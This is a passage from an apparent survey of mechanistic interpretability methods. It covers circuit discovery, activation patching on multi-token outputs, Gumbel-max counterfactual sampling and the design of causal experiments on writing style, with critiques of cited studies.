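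The next experiment used edge attribution patching to find connections that consistently ranked in the top ten across batches of prompts. In the two-layer model, keeping only the 14 of 32 attention heads linked to those connections gave a recovered accuracy of 85% on the simplest queries. In a model with 500 million parameters, the same procedure gave only 5–10%, because many of the top connections involved MLP layers and few heads qualified. Keeping 14 of the 24 layers whole raised this to 72%, but such a large circuit explains little.

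Mean ablation could not distinguish a good circuit from an arbitrary one. It seemed to give much smaller circuits, in one case a single head with 99% recovered accuracy, but random circuits of the same size did about as well. The prompts were so uniform that the average activation probably kept most of the information needed for the task. Activation patching results also varied a lot between prompts of the same type, so even a strict template does not guarantee a single mechanism.

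Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied a narrower task from computer code. The text "print(str(str(123" needs three closing brackets, and the seven models tested have separate tokens for one, two, three and four brackets, so there are four candidate answers. Most components that favoured the right token did so reliably for only one of the four cases. One head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. Strengthening the most reliable components raised accuracy from 0% to around 100% in some models, and the same procedure improved arithmetic by up to about 20%. These models sometimes failed even though they contained components that favoured the right answer, which a search for one circuit per task could easily overlook.

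Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, tested four complete algorithms that a language model might use to answer a question in ordinary English. They told Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. They then searched the model for the intermediate variables of these algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. Their method, Boundless DAS, extends distributed alignment search by also learning how many dimensions a variable occupies.

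A swap can distinguish between the four algorithms. For example, suppose the original question has limits of 2.00 and 6.00 and a price of 1.00, which is too low. The donor has limits of 3.00 and 8.00 and a price of 9.00, which is too high. The right answer to both is "No", but two of the algorithms predict "Yes" after the swap.

| Variable copied from the donor | Predicted answer | Predictions that came true | With a random rotation |
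|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | Yes | 85% or more at best | About 50% |
| The same check, in an algorithm that also has a separate check of the upper limit | Yes | 85% or more at best | About 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | No | About 72% at best | About 60% |
| The two limits together | No | About 72% at best | About 60% |

The percentages are averages over many random questions. Alpaca answers 85% of questions correctly, so the first two algorithms do about as well as one could expect. The comparison with the other two isn't entirely fair, though, because a yes-or-no variable is easier to fit than a midpoint that can take hundreds of values. A random rotation is also a weak baseline for a trained rotation with 16.8 million parameters. Training the rotation on a copy of Alpaca with random weights would be a stronger control.

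### Discourse relations as a choice between two endings

A discourse relation is the connection between two statements, such as cause, contrast or example. Text that expresses one has no single correct next word, since "Bob is hungry, so" could continue in many ways. *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) made patching possible by giving the model two endings to choose from. The correct ending is "he goes to the canteen" after "so" and "the canteen is closed" after "but". The prompt lists both endings, and only the connecting word changes.

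GPT-2 medium could not do this task without further training. After it learned the format, its accuracy was still close to chance, at 46% on the original connecting words and 58% on the substitutes. Training on the task itself raised both figures to about 80%. Miao and Kan then ran edge attribution patching for 13 relations. On average, circuits of about 200 connections, or 0.2% of the model, reached around 90% faithfulness, while random circuits of the same size had almost none.

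A second baseline, the circuit for indirect object identification rebuilt in the same model, reached about 50%, although it has nothing to do with discourse. Miao and Kan divide by the full model's logit difference without subtracting a corrupted baseline, and the corrupted run's logit difference is far below zero because the model chooses the other ending. Rescaling their average logit differences as for adders, with the corrupted run at 0 and the full model at 1, puts the discourse circuits at roughly 0.95 and the indirect-object circuit at roughly 0.74. Much of the restored behaviour therefore seems to come from general mechanisms for choosing between options in the prompt. For two relations, plain continuation ("and") and restatement ("in other words"), the indirect-object circuit did at least as well as the discourse circuits.

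The two-option format also leaves out much of what people mean by understanding discourse, since the model never has to generate an ending or infer a relation that no connecting word marks. The circuit comes from a model trained for this specific task, and Miao and Kan included the roughly 20% of cases that the model got wrong.

The alternative endings are another concern because a language model wrote them under instructions to make the relation as obvious as possible, for instance by using negation for contrasts. GPT-2 could learn to match "but" with negative wording and ignore Bob's hunger. One of the researchers judged a sample of 40 endings valid, and 65 human-written endings gave similar results, but neither check rules out this shortcut. A direct test would change the first statement so that the other ending becomes correct, while keeping the connecting word and both endings the same.

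### Arithmetic and grammar in the same models

Several of these studies borrow a method from work on other tasks, but they use different models and measures, so their circuits are hard to compare. Kisako and colleagues used EAP-IG on ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks include sums in numerals ("2 \* 1 + 3"), the same sums in words, and copying a sum in words without calculating it. The language tasks include subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". The table gives the faithfulness on each task of each Qwen3-8B circuit, limited to the top 2.5% of connections.

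| Circuit found on | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Writing out a sum | Verb agreement | "He" or "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Writing out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

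The circuits for sums in numerals and in words are nearly interchangeable, so they don't depend much on how the numbers are written. Neither works at all on the two grammar tasks, but the verb-agreement circuit reaches 0.24 on sums, 40% of the arithmetic circuit's score. Testing random circuits of the same size would show whether this score comes from shared arithmetic or just from parts that help with any answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the grammar circuits scored no more than 0.07 on sums in numerals, so the amount of sharing may depend on the model.

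Kisako and colleagues also compared the circuits for two tasks that involve nested structure. The model had to name the part of "6 + 2 \* 5" to calculate first, or find the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. If a model used one mechanism for nested structure, the circuit for each task should also work on the other. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence circuit reached only 0.18 on expressions, compared with 0.57 for the expression circuit, and the expression circuit did similarly poorly on sentences.

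The main limitation is that the search scored only the first token of each answer. If the answer is "2 \* 5", only the 2 is scored. If it is "twenty-seven", the first token may settle only the tens. Kisako and colleagues rescored four tasks in Qwen3-8B using whole answers, but did not repeat the search itself. Most results changed little, but the grammar circuits did worse on choosing which part of an expression to calculate first. First-token scoring had therefore made that task look more closely related to grammar than it was.

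When answers are longer, overlap between two tasks' correct outputs can also inflate a circuit's transfer score. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a model to edit strings of symbols. Copying "A B C D" leaves it unchanged and swapping its ends gives "D B C A", so the two middle symbols are the same in both outputs. The copying circuit averaged 0.64 on the swapping task across all positions, but 0.01 at the positions where the two correct outputs differ.

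Kisako and colleagues' paired inputs also match more closely in some tasks than in others. An agreement pair changes "keys" to "key", while an arithmetic pair can replace "2 \* 12 + 3" with "13 − 4 + 9", which changes every number and one of the two operators. The arithmetic circuit therefore includes the components that read the question as well as those that calculate the answer. Some models also did poorly on some tasks. Accuracy on sums in words ranged from 41% to 85%, and Qwen3-1.7B got only 43% of the agreement questions right. The separation held with larger circuits and with circuits sized to reach a fixed faithfulness, but the study tested it with only one search method and only English prompts.

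The method transferred from arithmetic to grammar, with one procedure for pairing, searching and scoring working on all ten tasks, but the circuits largely did not transfer. A head that matters for sums may have no role in choosing a verb, so each new language task needs its own search and controls.

### Which methods work on which tasks

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares methods on shared tasks, and Arad and colleagues report the results of a 2025 contest based on it. In the part on finding circuits, each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The score is the average gap between the circuits' faithfulness and 1, so a lower score is better. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B.

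| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Circuits for indirect object identification are about as easy to find as circuits for arithmetic, and almost any gradient-based method finds good ones for both. The methods do worse on multiple choice and school science questions, where plain EAP performs at least as well as EAP-IG. A method's success on the first two tasks is therefore a poor predictor of its success on less uniform text.

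Contestants sometimes improved on these baselines by averaging the scores of several methods, or by discarding connections whose scores changed sign across resamples of the training examples. No method was best in every case. One method, which scores whole paths from input to output, had a gap of only 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5.

The other part of the benchmark tests how well methods locate a variable, and arithmetic is among its hardest tasks. The table shows how often swapping a variable with DAS gave the predicted answer in Llama-3.1-8B.

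| Variable | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| The carry in two-digit addition | 54% | 65% |
| The position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 77% | 91% |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question | 94% | 100% |
| The country a city is in | 58% | 64% |
| The continent a city is in | 75% | 83% |

DAS was the best of the benchmark's original methods. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a small number of active features, did no better than the model's own neurons. The contest's newer non-linear projections raised the average score for a city's country from 58% to 70%, but the projection tested on the carry scored 53%, no better than DAS.

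The carry may be hard to isolate partly because of the test, since a swap has to produce one exact number, whereas a multiple-choice question has only four possible answers. Large models may also not compute a carry in the form the algorithm assumes. In Gemma-2-2B, DAS reached 35% at its best layer, the same as copying the entire activation, so the search had not isolated a carry. Both explanations are compatible with a nearly perfect circuit for addition.

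## Measuring effects on text of many tokens

When a model writes a paragraph, an experimenter can no longer read the effect of a patch at one known position. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. If a patch changes the first word of an answer from "The" to "Waves", the model continues a different sentence, and its later activations differ because of the new word as well as the patch. Most programs also sample each token at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different texts even without a patch. Once one text has an extra word, token 20 in one run no longer corresponds to token 20 in the other. Many texts are also acceptable, so a changed text is not necessarily worse.

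According to Sun, almost all work on circuits uses tasks with a single output token. Researchers who study longer outputs have adapted the existing measurements in several ways, and the adapted measurements can give different results for the same patch.

### One patch, several measurements

Suppose a model reviews films in two words. The first word is "Very" or "Quite", each with probability 0.5. After either word, the second is "good" with probability 0.9 or "bad" with probability 0.1. A patch swaps these two probabilities after "Quite", so that "bad" now has 0.9, and changes nothing else.

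| Measurement | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|
| Score of the first token | None |
| Log-probability of "Very good" | None |
| Log-probability of "Quite good" | Falls by 2.20 |
| Next-token divergence along "Very good" | 0 |
| Next-token divergence along "Quite good" | 1.76 |
| Divergence over all possible texts | 0.88 |
| Share of generated reviews that are positive | Falls from 90% to 50% |

A first-token score can work if the experimenter forces the answer into a known place. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, used prompts that led the model to write "The answer is" just before its answer. They then measured the margin at the next token:

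M = logit of the right answer token − highest logit of any other token

Dura and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 32 arithmetic word problems. In one run the model reasoned step by step before answering (chain of thought), and in the other it answered directly. The two runs have different lengths, so their positions have no natural match. They therefore took a head's output at each token of the reasoning in turn and inserted it at a single place in the direct run, right after "The answer is".

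No single head had a meaningful effect, so they grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, took the three most influential heads for each group, and patched them all together. This moved the direct run's margin and its whole output distribution towards those of the reasoned run. Activations from the reasoning on a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the shift. These results concern the first token of the answer, so they can't show whether the model would have completed a longer answer correctly. In free text the first token is even less informative, because it is often a word like "The" that could begin almost any answer.

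The log-probability of a fixed continuation depends on every token of the answer. To compute it, the experimenter feeds the model a chosen text a = (a₁, …, a_T), regardless of what the model would have written, and adds up the log-probabilities of the text's tokens. This procedure is called teacher forcing.

S(a) = Σ log P(aₜ | prompt, a₁ … aₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) used this score for models that read numbers from bar charts, because a number can take several tokens. The researchers made pairs of charts that differed in the height of one bar, subtracted one chart's answer score from the other's, and normalised the result as for a logit difference. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patching the image region around the changed top of the bar restored 0.78 of the original preference, while patching the unchanged body of the bar restored 0.33.

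This works well when there are two definite answers to compare. With a paragraph, the chosen text is only one of many that the model could have written, and a patch may change the others more, as it does in the film example. The score also falls as the text gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a text of 20 tokens scores −13.9 and one of 40 tokens scores −27.7. Teacher forcing also replaces the model's output with the chosen text after every token, so the score leaves out any errors that would have built up in the model's own text.

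Sun proposes two measurements that compare whole distributions and not just the probability of the chosen token. Let P be the unpatched model, P′ the patched one, and t\* a reference text. The first measurement adds up the KL divergence at each position of the reference text:

next-token divergence = Σ KL(P(tᵢ | prompt, t\*₁ … t\*ᵢ₋₁) ‖ P′(tᵢ | prompt, t\*₁ … t\*ᵢ₋₁))

The second compares the probabilities of complete texts:

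joint divergence = KL(P(t₁ … tₙ | prompt) ‖ P′(t₁ … tₙ | prompt))

The joint divergence equals the average next-token divergence over the texts that the unpatched model writes. In the film example, half of these begin with "Very" and contribute 0, and half begin with "Quite" and contribute 1.76, so the average is 0.88. An experimenter can estimate this average for paragraphs by sampling some from the unpatched model, since there are too many possible paragraphs to list. Both measurements help find components that affect the text in any way, but they reveal little about the kind of effect, because a patch that replaces "big" with "large" can score as highly as one that replaces "good" with "bad".

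### Patching against the model's own response

All of these measurements still need a second input to supply the patch, and an open-ended request often has no natural counterpart with a different correct answer. Sun's clean-to-clean patching uses the model's own response instead:

1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Pad the prompt with blank tokens until it is as long as the text with the response, run the model on it, and store the activations.
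3. Run the model on the text with the response, and patch in the stored activations one component at a time.

effect of component c = L(response run with c taken from the blank run) − L(response run)

L can be any loss, such as one of the divergences above. A large effect means the component helps reproduce this particular response, compared with a baseline in which the model had written nothing. Sun estimated these effects with EAP-IG.

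Sun applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using questions about whether statements on sport were plausible. Sun divided the questions at random into five sets and ranked each model's connections by importance on each set. The rankings agreed significantly more across sets when the models reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. Sun suggests that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more likely to reuse the same components.

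The blank baseline could be a simpler explanation for why the rankings agree. Padding removes everything about the response, including its grammar, so components that help write any English sentence should rank highly. Longer responses contain more sentences, which could produce this agreement even if the reasoning varied. For many purposes, a better baseline would be another fluent response that lacks only the property under study.

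### Letting the patched model write

The most direct approach is to let the patched model generate complete texts, called rollouts, and score them:

effect = average score of patched rollouts − average score of unpatched rollouts

This measures the text a reader would see, including how earlier words affect later ones. It is the only one of these measurements that needs a scorer, and its results can be noisy.

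Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, scored rollouts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They patched the residual stream from one token of a step-by-step solution into the last token of a prompt that asked for only the answer, then let the model continue freely and checked its final number. LLaMA 3.1 8B got 8.7% of the problems right when answering directly and 84.6% with reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer.

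That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half of the layers. A solution of 100 tokens gives some 1,600 patches. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly work. The success rate of individual patches is more informative, and it ranged from 18.2% to 32.7% depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the patches that had worked with random vectors of the same size, the model still reached the right answer in 20.7% of cases. Disturbing the model therefore explains some of the successes, but not most.

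Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that single activations hold information that helps solve the problem. But a patch could also work by making the model reason step by step, despite the instruction not to, and then solve the problem in the ordinary way. The texts LLaMA wrote after patching fit this second explanation well.

| What the patched model wrote | Share with the right answer |
|---|---|
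| A full solution in words | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 51.8% |
| A shortened solution | 36.6% |
| Only a final answer | 10.8% |

Patching from the best single location in the first quarter of the reasoning worked for 71% of problems under one generous length limit and 80% under another. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, patches from the last quarter worked best, but only after a search over at least 50 locations. Early activations seem to start a calculation more than they supply its result. Patching from the reasoning on a different problem would distinguish these explanations. If the model still reasoned to the right answer for its own problem, the patch must have caused it to reason rather than given it the solution.

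### When to apply the patch

In a single-token task, the experimenter patches and measures in the same pass through the model. Generating a longer text takes many passes. The model first processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for later passes, then processes each new token separately. The experimenter can patch during the prompt, at one generated token, or at every token, and each choice tests a different claim.

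A patch to the prompt can influence the entire text, because later tokens attend to the patched positions. The patch should not be repeated during generation. The stored activations belong to words in the prompt, and inserting them again at each step would overwrite the activation of the word the model had just written. This would disrupt the model's processing of its own text, and the score would reflect both this damage and the intended effect. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, prevents this by skipping the patch whenever the model processes a single token.

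The experiment used Qwen3 models, which can either write out their thinking before answering or answer at once. The prompts contained requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing at least 300 words. Thinking tended to help with requirements that involve planning, like word counts, and to hurt with those that need precision, like avoiding commas. Senthil Kumar collected 215 cases in which a model met a requirement in one mode and failed it in the other. Each patch copied one layer's attention or MLP output at the prompt tokens from the successful mode into the failing one. The model then wrote a new answer, and the program checked it. The table shows how often patching attention output made the new answer meet the requirement, averaged over layers.

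| Model size | Planning requirements | Precision requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 23.4% | 31.4% |
| 4 billion | 40.0% | 58.3% |
| 8 billion | 18.9% | 37.4% |
| 14 billion | 14.1% | 43.5% |

Senthil Kumar takes the higher rates for precision as a sign that the prompt's activations more often contain what the model needs for those requirements, while planning may depend on the written thinking. But the design has a serious problem, because the patch should replace each activation with a copy of itself, apart from rounding errors. The two modes' prompts differ only in an empty thinking block at the end of the no-thinking version, and the patch covers only the positions before it. In these models, a position's activations depend only on that position and earlier ones, so they should be the same in both modes.

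Rounding errors could still explain the results. Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is written, and with it the rest of the text. This would explain why patching attention, MLP layers or the whole residual stream gave almost the same rates, and why the gap between the two kinds of requirement hardly varied with depth. It might also explain the gap itself, because the failing runs for precision include long written thinking, which gives them more chances to diverge. A control that reinserts each run's own activations would show how many failures disappear without any real patch. Until someone runs it, the table isn't evidence about what the prompt's activations contain.

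Patching activations at one token can show when a model makes a decision. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their replacement model suggested that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. They then changed Haiku's own activations there, suppressing those features and adding one for "green" from another poem. This made the second line more likely to end in "green", while the same change at any other token had no effect.

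Changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it, so that the line made sense with its new ending. Measuring only the final word would have missed this, and measuring only the first word might have detected a change without showing that it fit the new ending. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) extended the experiment to 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Across these models, adding the average difference between two sets of activations changed both the later word and the words before it.

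### Correct and false answers from one prompt

Comparing different prompts makes it hard to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the text the model has begun to write. To hold the prompt constant, Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. One prompt began with the false premise "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", which a model can either correct or accept. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were false.

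Before the first token, the KL divergence between the correct and false runs was zero because their inputs were identical. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, it rose above 0.5 at the next step. The runs already had different first words by then, so some increase was to be expected, but Akarlar describes the rise as an early commitment to a true or false answer.

Akarlar then copied the residual stream at one layer from a correct run into a false one, or the reverse, right after the first generated token. Each rate below comes from 24 trials on 8 prompts.

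| Patch | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| False run into correct run, which then becomes false | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Correct run into false run, which then becomes correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |

The paper's controls do not support its conclusion that pushing the model into a false answer is much easier than pushing it out of one. When Akarlar resampled the prompts without a patch, only 10.4% of the answers were correct, so a disturbance that erased the model's earlier progress would stop most correct runs from ending in a correct answer. Measuring the effect of the false activations would require inserting activations from a second correct run into the correct one, but all of the patching controls started from false runs.

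The evidence for correction is also weak. The best layer's 33.3% is significantly above the 10.4% baseline (p = 0.025), but that test doesn't account for picking the best of 28 layers. The difference between 33.3% and the 12.5% obtained with activations from a different prompt falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.056).

Akarlar also reports that correction requires a sustained patch, citing a rise in success at layer 20 from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four. But elsewhere the paper gives rates of 29.2% and 33.3% for what appears to be the same one-step patch at that layer. With 24 trials, these three rates correspond to 3, 7 and 8 successes. The apparent benefit of patching four steps is no larger than the variation between repeats of the one-step experiment.

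Patching every step is more appropriate when the claim is that the model needs a component throughout the text. Dura and colleagues ablated their selected heads at every token while the model reasoned. Accuracy on the 32 problems fell from 65.6% to zero with the heads chosen by one measurement, and to 37.5% with heads chosen at random. In a stricter control, they ablated heads chosen for their response to random activations, and accuracy fell to 12.5%. The difference between none and four correct answers out of 32 could be chance, so removing the selected heads may just disrupt the model in general. General disruption would also explain why some of the resulting texts mixed in material from the worked example in the prompt or never reached the phrase "The answer is".

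### Replaying the sampling noise

Greedy decoding removes random variation, but it gives only one text per prompt and can turn a negligible difference into a different sentence. Sampling many texts gives a better picture of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't pair each patched text with an unpatched one for comparison. The Gumbel-max method pairs them by separating the model's calculation from the sampler's randomness.

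For each token v in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise from the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest total:

noise(v) = −log(−log u)

next token = the v with the largest log P(v) + noise(v)

Over many draws, this method selects each token in proportion to its probability. Fixing the noise removes all randomness, so the experimenter can patch the model, reuse the same noise, and see how that particular text would have changed.

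In this example, a model continues "The sea was" with one of three tokens. The table shows how one set of noise values affects its choice before and after two interventions.

| | calm | cold | wild | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Log-probability | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 | |
| Noise | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.40 | |
| Total | −0.49 | −0.10 | −1.21 | cold |
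| Probability after a weak patch | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | |
| Total with the same noise | −1.41 | −0.10 | −0.29 | cold |
| Probability after a strong patch | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | |
| Total with the same noise | −2.10 | −0.51 | 0.04 | wild |

The weak patch makes "wild" the most likely word, but this text keeps "cold". Of the noise values that produce "cold" without the patch, about 77% still produce it with the weak patch. With fresh noise, "cold" would appear only 30% of the time. Reusing the noise therefore avoids many changes that come from resampling rather than from the patch. When a word does change, the model continues from the new word, using the noise stored for each later position.

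*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) calls the property behind this "counterfactual stability". A token can replace the original one only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. If a model chose A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it must choose A again when the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. In the example above, neither patch could have changed "cold" to "calm".

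To replay the noise, Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes much less memory than saving a noise value for every word in the vocabulary. Setting the same seed is not enough, because if the experimenter edits the tenth word and restarts generation from there, the generator supplies the random numbers that belonged to the first word. In their illustration, a model says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When the experimenter changes "blue" to "purple", ordinary sampling produces an unrelated remark, while replaying the noise produces a sentence about the colour of lavender.

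Sometimes the noise was not recorded, for instance when the text came from an earlier experiment. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) handles this case by sampling noise values that would have made the model write the observed text. Many values qualify, so the result is a set of possible counterfactual texts. The paper uses the method to study steering, edits to stored facts and instruction training in models including GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8B. Interventions meant to change one property also changed others. For example, some that targeted gender altered unrelated parts of the text. Such comparisons can overstate the number of separate side effects, though, because one changed word early in a text can cause many later changes.

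Whether the replayed text is the one that the model would have written depends on the sampler. Another common sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into sections, one for each token, then draws a random number and picks the section that contains it. With the original probabilities, "calm" occupies 0 to 0.5, "cold" 0.5 to 0.8, and "wild" 0.8 to 1, so the number 0.6 gives "cold". After the weak patch, "wild" occupies 0.5 to 1, and the same number gives "wild". Both samplers follow the model's probabilities exactly but produce different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is partly a convention, which they justify by its long use in models of human decisions. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) instead treats the choice of token as truly random and ignores how the software makes it.

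Restricting the sampler to the most probable tokens, as many programs do, removes the guarantee of stability. A patch might push the original word just outside the permitted set, so that another word replaces it, even though the original word's probability rose relative to that of its replacement.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that the method preserves tokens when it should preserve meaning. Suppose a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The replayed noise favours "2" again, although the first choice was cautious and the second is reckless. Pona and colleagues instead classify the original action as cautious or brave, and make actions of the same kind more likely in the new scene. This gives more sensible results when a token's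 meaning changes, but the results depend on the categories, which can come from an expert or a second language model. Too few categories hide important differences between actions, and too many make the results hard to interpret.

The noise can also become misaligned with the words in long texts. Each noise value is tied to a position number, so if the patched text gains a word, noise that originally helped select a noun may now apply to a verb. The two texts can then differ almost as much as two independent samples. The method is therefore most informative before the texts become misaligned.

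Replaying noise can still make rollout scores more precise, whether or not it gives a true counterfactual. The experimenter generates a patched and an unpatched text with the same noise, scores both, takes the difference, and repeats this with new noise. The average effect is the same as with independent samples, but the differences usually vary less because the paired texts share much of their wording. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) similarly uses shared noise to compare two models. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses it to rewrite a student's work as if it had earned a different mark, while keeping it close to the original.

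## Designing a causal experiment on style

Style is how a writer says something (word choice, syntax, tone, register), as distinct from its content. "We regret to inform you of the cancellation of tomorrow's meeting" and "Sorry, tomorrow's meeting is off" give the same news in different styles. An experimenter looking for the parts of a model that produce the formal version has almost none of the advantages of arithmetic. Neither sentence is the correct answer, and the formality comes from the grammar and several words rather than a single token. Style and content also vary together in ordinary text, since people write formally about contracts and casually about lunch. Nobody has an algorithm for writing formally, let alone for writing like Herman Melville, so the experimenter can't swap a known intermediate value, such as a carry, and predict the exact output.

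An experiment can still show that changing certain components makes a model's writing more formal by a stated measure, and that comparable changes to other components do not.

### Narrowing the property

An experiment's result can depend on how the style is defined. In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) examined GYAFC, a standard collection of informal sentences with formal rewrites. An ordinary formality classifier accepted 91.1% of the rewrites, but GPT-4o, applying stricter criteria to a sample of 1,000, accepted only 9.8%. The people who wrote the rewrites had mostly removed slang and mistakes, which made the sentences more formal than the originals but not formal in an absolute sense.

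Yu and colleagues define three levels of formality by observable features. Informal text has slang, emojis or grammatical errors. Casual text is grammatically clean but uses contractions or addresses the reader directly. Formal text contains hedges, nouns made from verbs ("the cancellation of") and passive constructions. Under a looser definition, a patch that only corrected the model's spelling would count as making it more formal.

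A single style feature is even easier to test. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 style features, including contractions, long words and the active voice. A program can count contractions, so two experimenters will get the same number.

"Melvillean" needs this treatment most. In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell apart sentences by Melville and four other novelists, with 87% accuracy. The words that most influenced it towards Melville included "whale", "Captain", "Stubbs" and "Pierre". By this measure, a patch that made a model write about whaling would count as making it more Melvillean. It would be better to choose features that can appear in a text on any subject, such as long sentences, semicolons or archaic pronouns, and test each one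 separately.

### Building pairs with the same content

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles, which is the kind of material the experiment needs. Few such texts exist, so researchers usually ask a language model to write pairs of sentences. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 pairs for each feature, varying the topic, length and tense from pair to pair. Human annotators judged whether each sentence had the intended feature, and their answers matched the labels 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

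Checking that the content matches is harder. Many researchers measure the similarity between the two versions, but a large change of style lowers similarity even if the meaning is intact. To test for this problem, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, made two rewrites of each source sentence, one with a large change of style and the same content, and another with a smaller change of style and a deliberate factual error. The table shows how well three measures correlated with human ratings of whether the content was preserved.

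| Measure | Ordinary rewrites | Rewrites built for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 70B, told the intended style | 0.64 | 0.82 |

All three look adequate on ordinary rewrites, probably because bad rewrites also tend to look unlike the source. When changes in style don't coincide with errors in content, only the language model is useful. A sensible check is to give a language model both versions and the intended style, ask whether any fact changed, and have a person review a sample of its answers.

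Pairs can also differ in features other than content and the intended style, such as length. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) audits a set of replies written at five levels from cold to warm. The warmest reply was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases. A classifier that saw only seven surface counts, such as words and punctuation marks, picked the right level 43.1% of the time, about twice the chance rate. Formality can also be confounded with length. In Yu and colleagues' data set, formal sentences average 13.8 words and informal ones 9.9, so a component that responds to length could be mistaken for one that responds to formality. The experimenter can include some pairs in which the informal version is longer. Forcing every pair to the same length is riskier, because hedges and nominalised verbs add words, and removing them removes part of the style.

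The two versions rarely line up token by token. One solution is to prompt the model with each version followed by the same opening of a new paragraph, such as "The station was". The model tends to continue in the style it has just read. The experimenter then patches only the shared opening, where the words are identical and any difference must come from the passage before it. GPT-2 also adds a different vector at each position, so the two passages should have the same number of tokens, even if this means discarding some pairs.

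Another option is a steering vector, a direction that the experimenter adds to the activations during generation to push the text towards some property. Experimenters usually compute one by subtracting the average activation on informal versions from the average on formal versions. Averaging removes the subject matter of individual pairs but keeps anything that differs consistently between the formal and informal versions, including length.

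### Choosing a scorer

A scorer turns each generated text into a number. The main options have different weaknesses.

| Scorer | Works well for | Main risk | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface counts | Features a program can find, such as contractions | Broken text can score well | Read a sample of the texts |
| Trained classifier | Scoring many texts for one style | It learns topics or names | Test it on pairs with the same content |
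| Language-model judge | Styles that are easy to describe in words | Order, formatting and labels sway it | Swap the order, hide the labels, compare with people |
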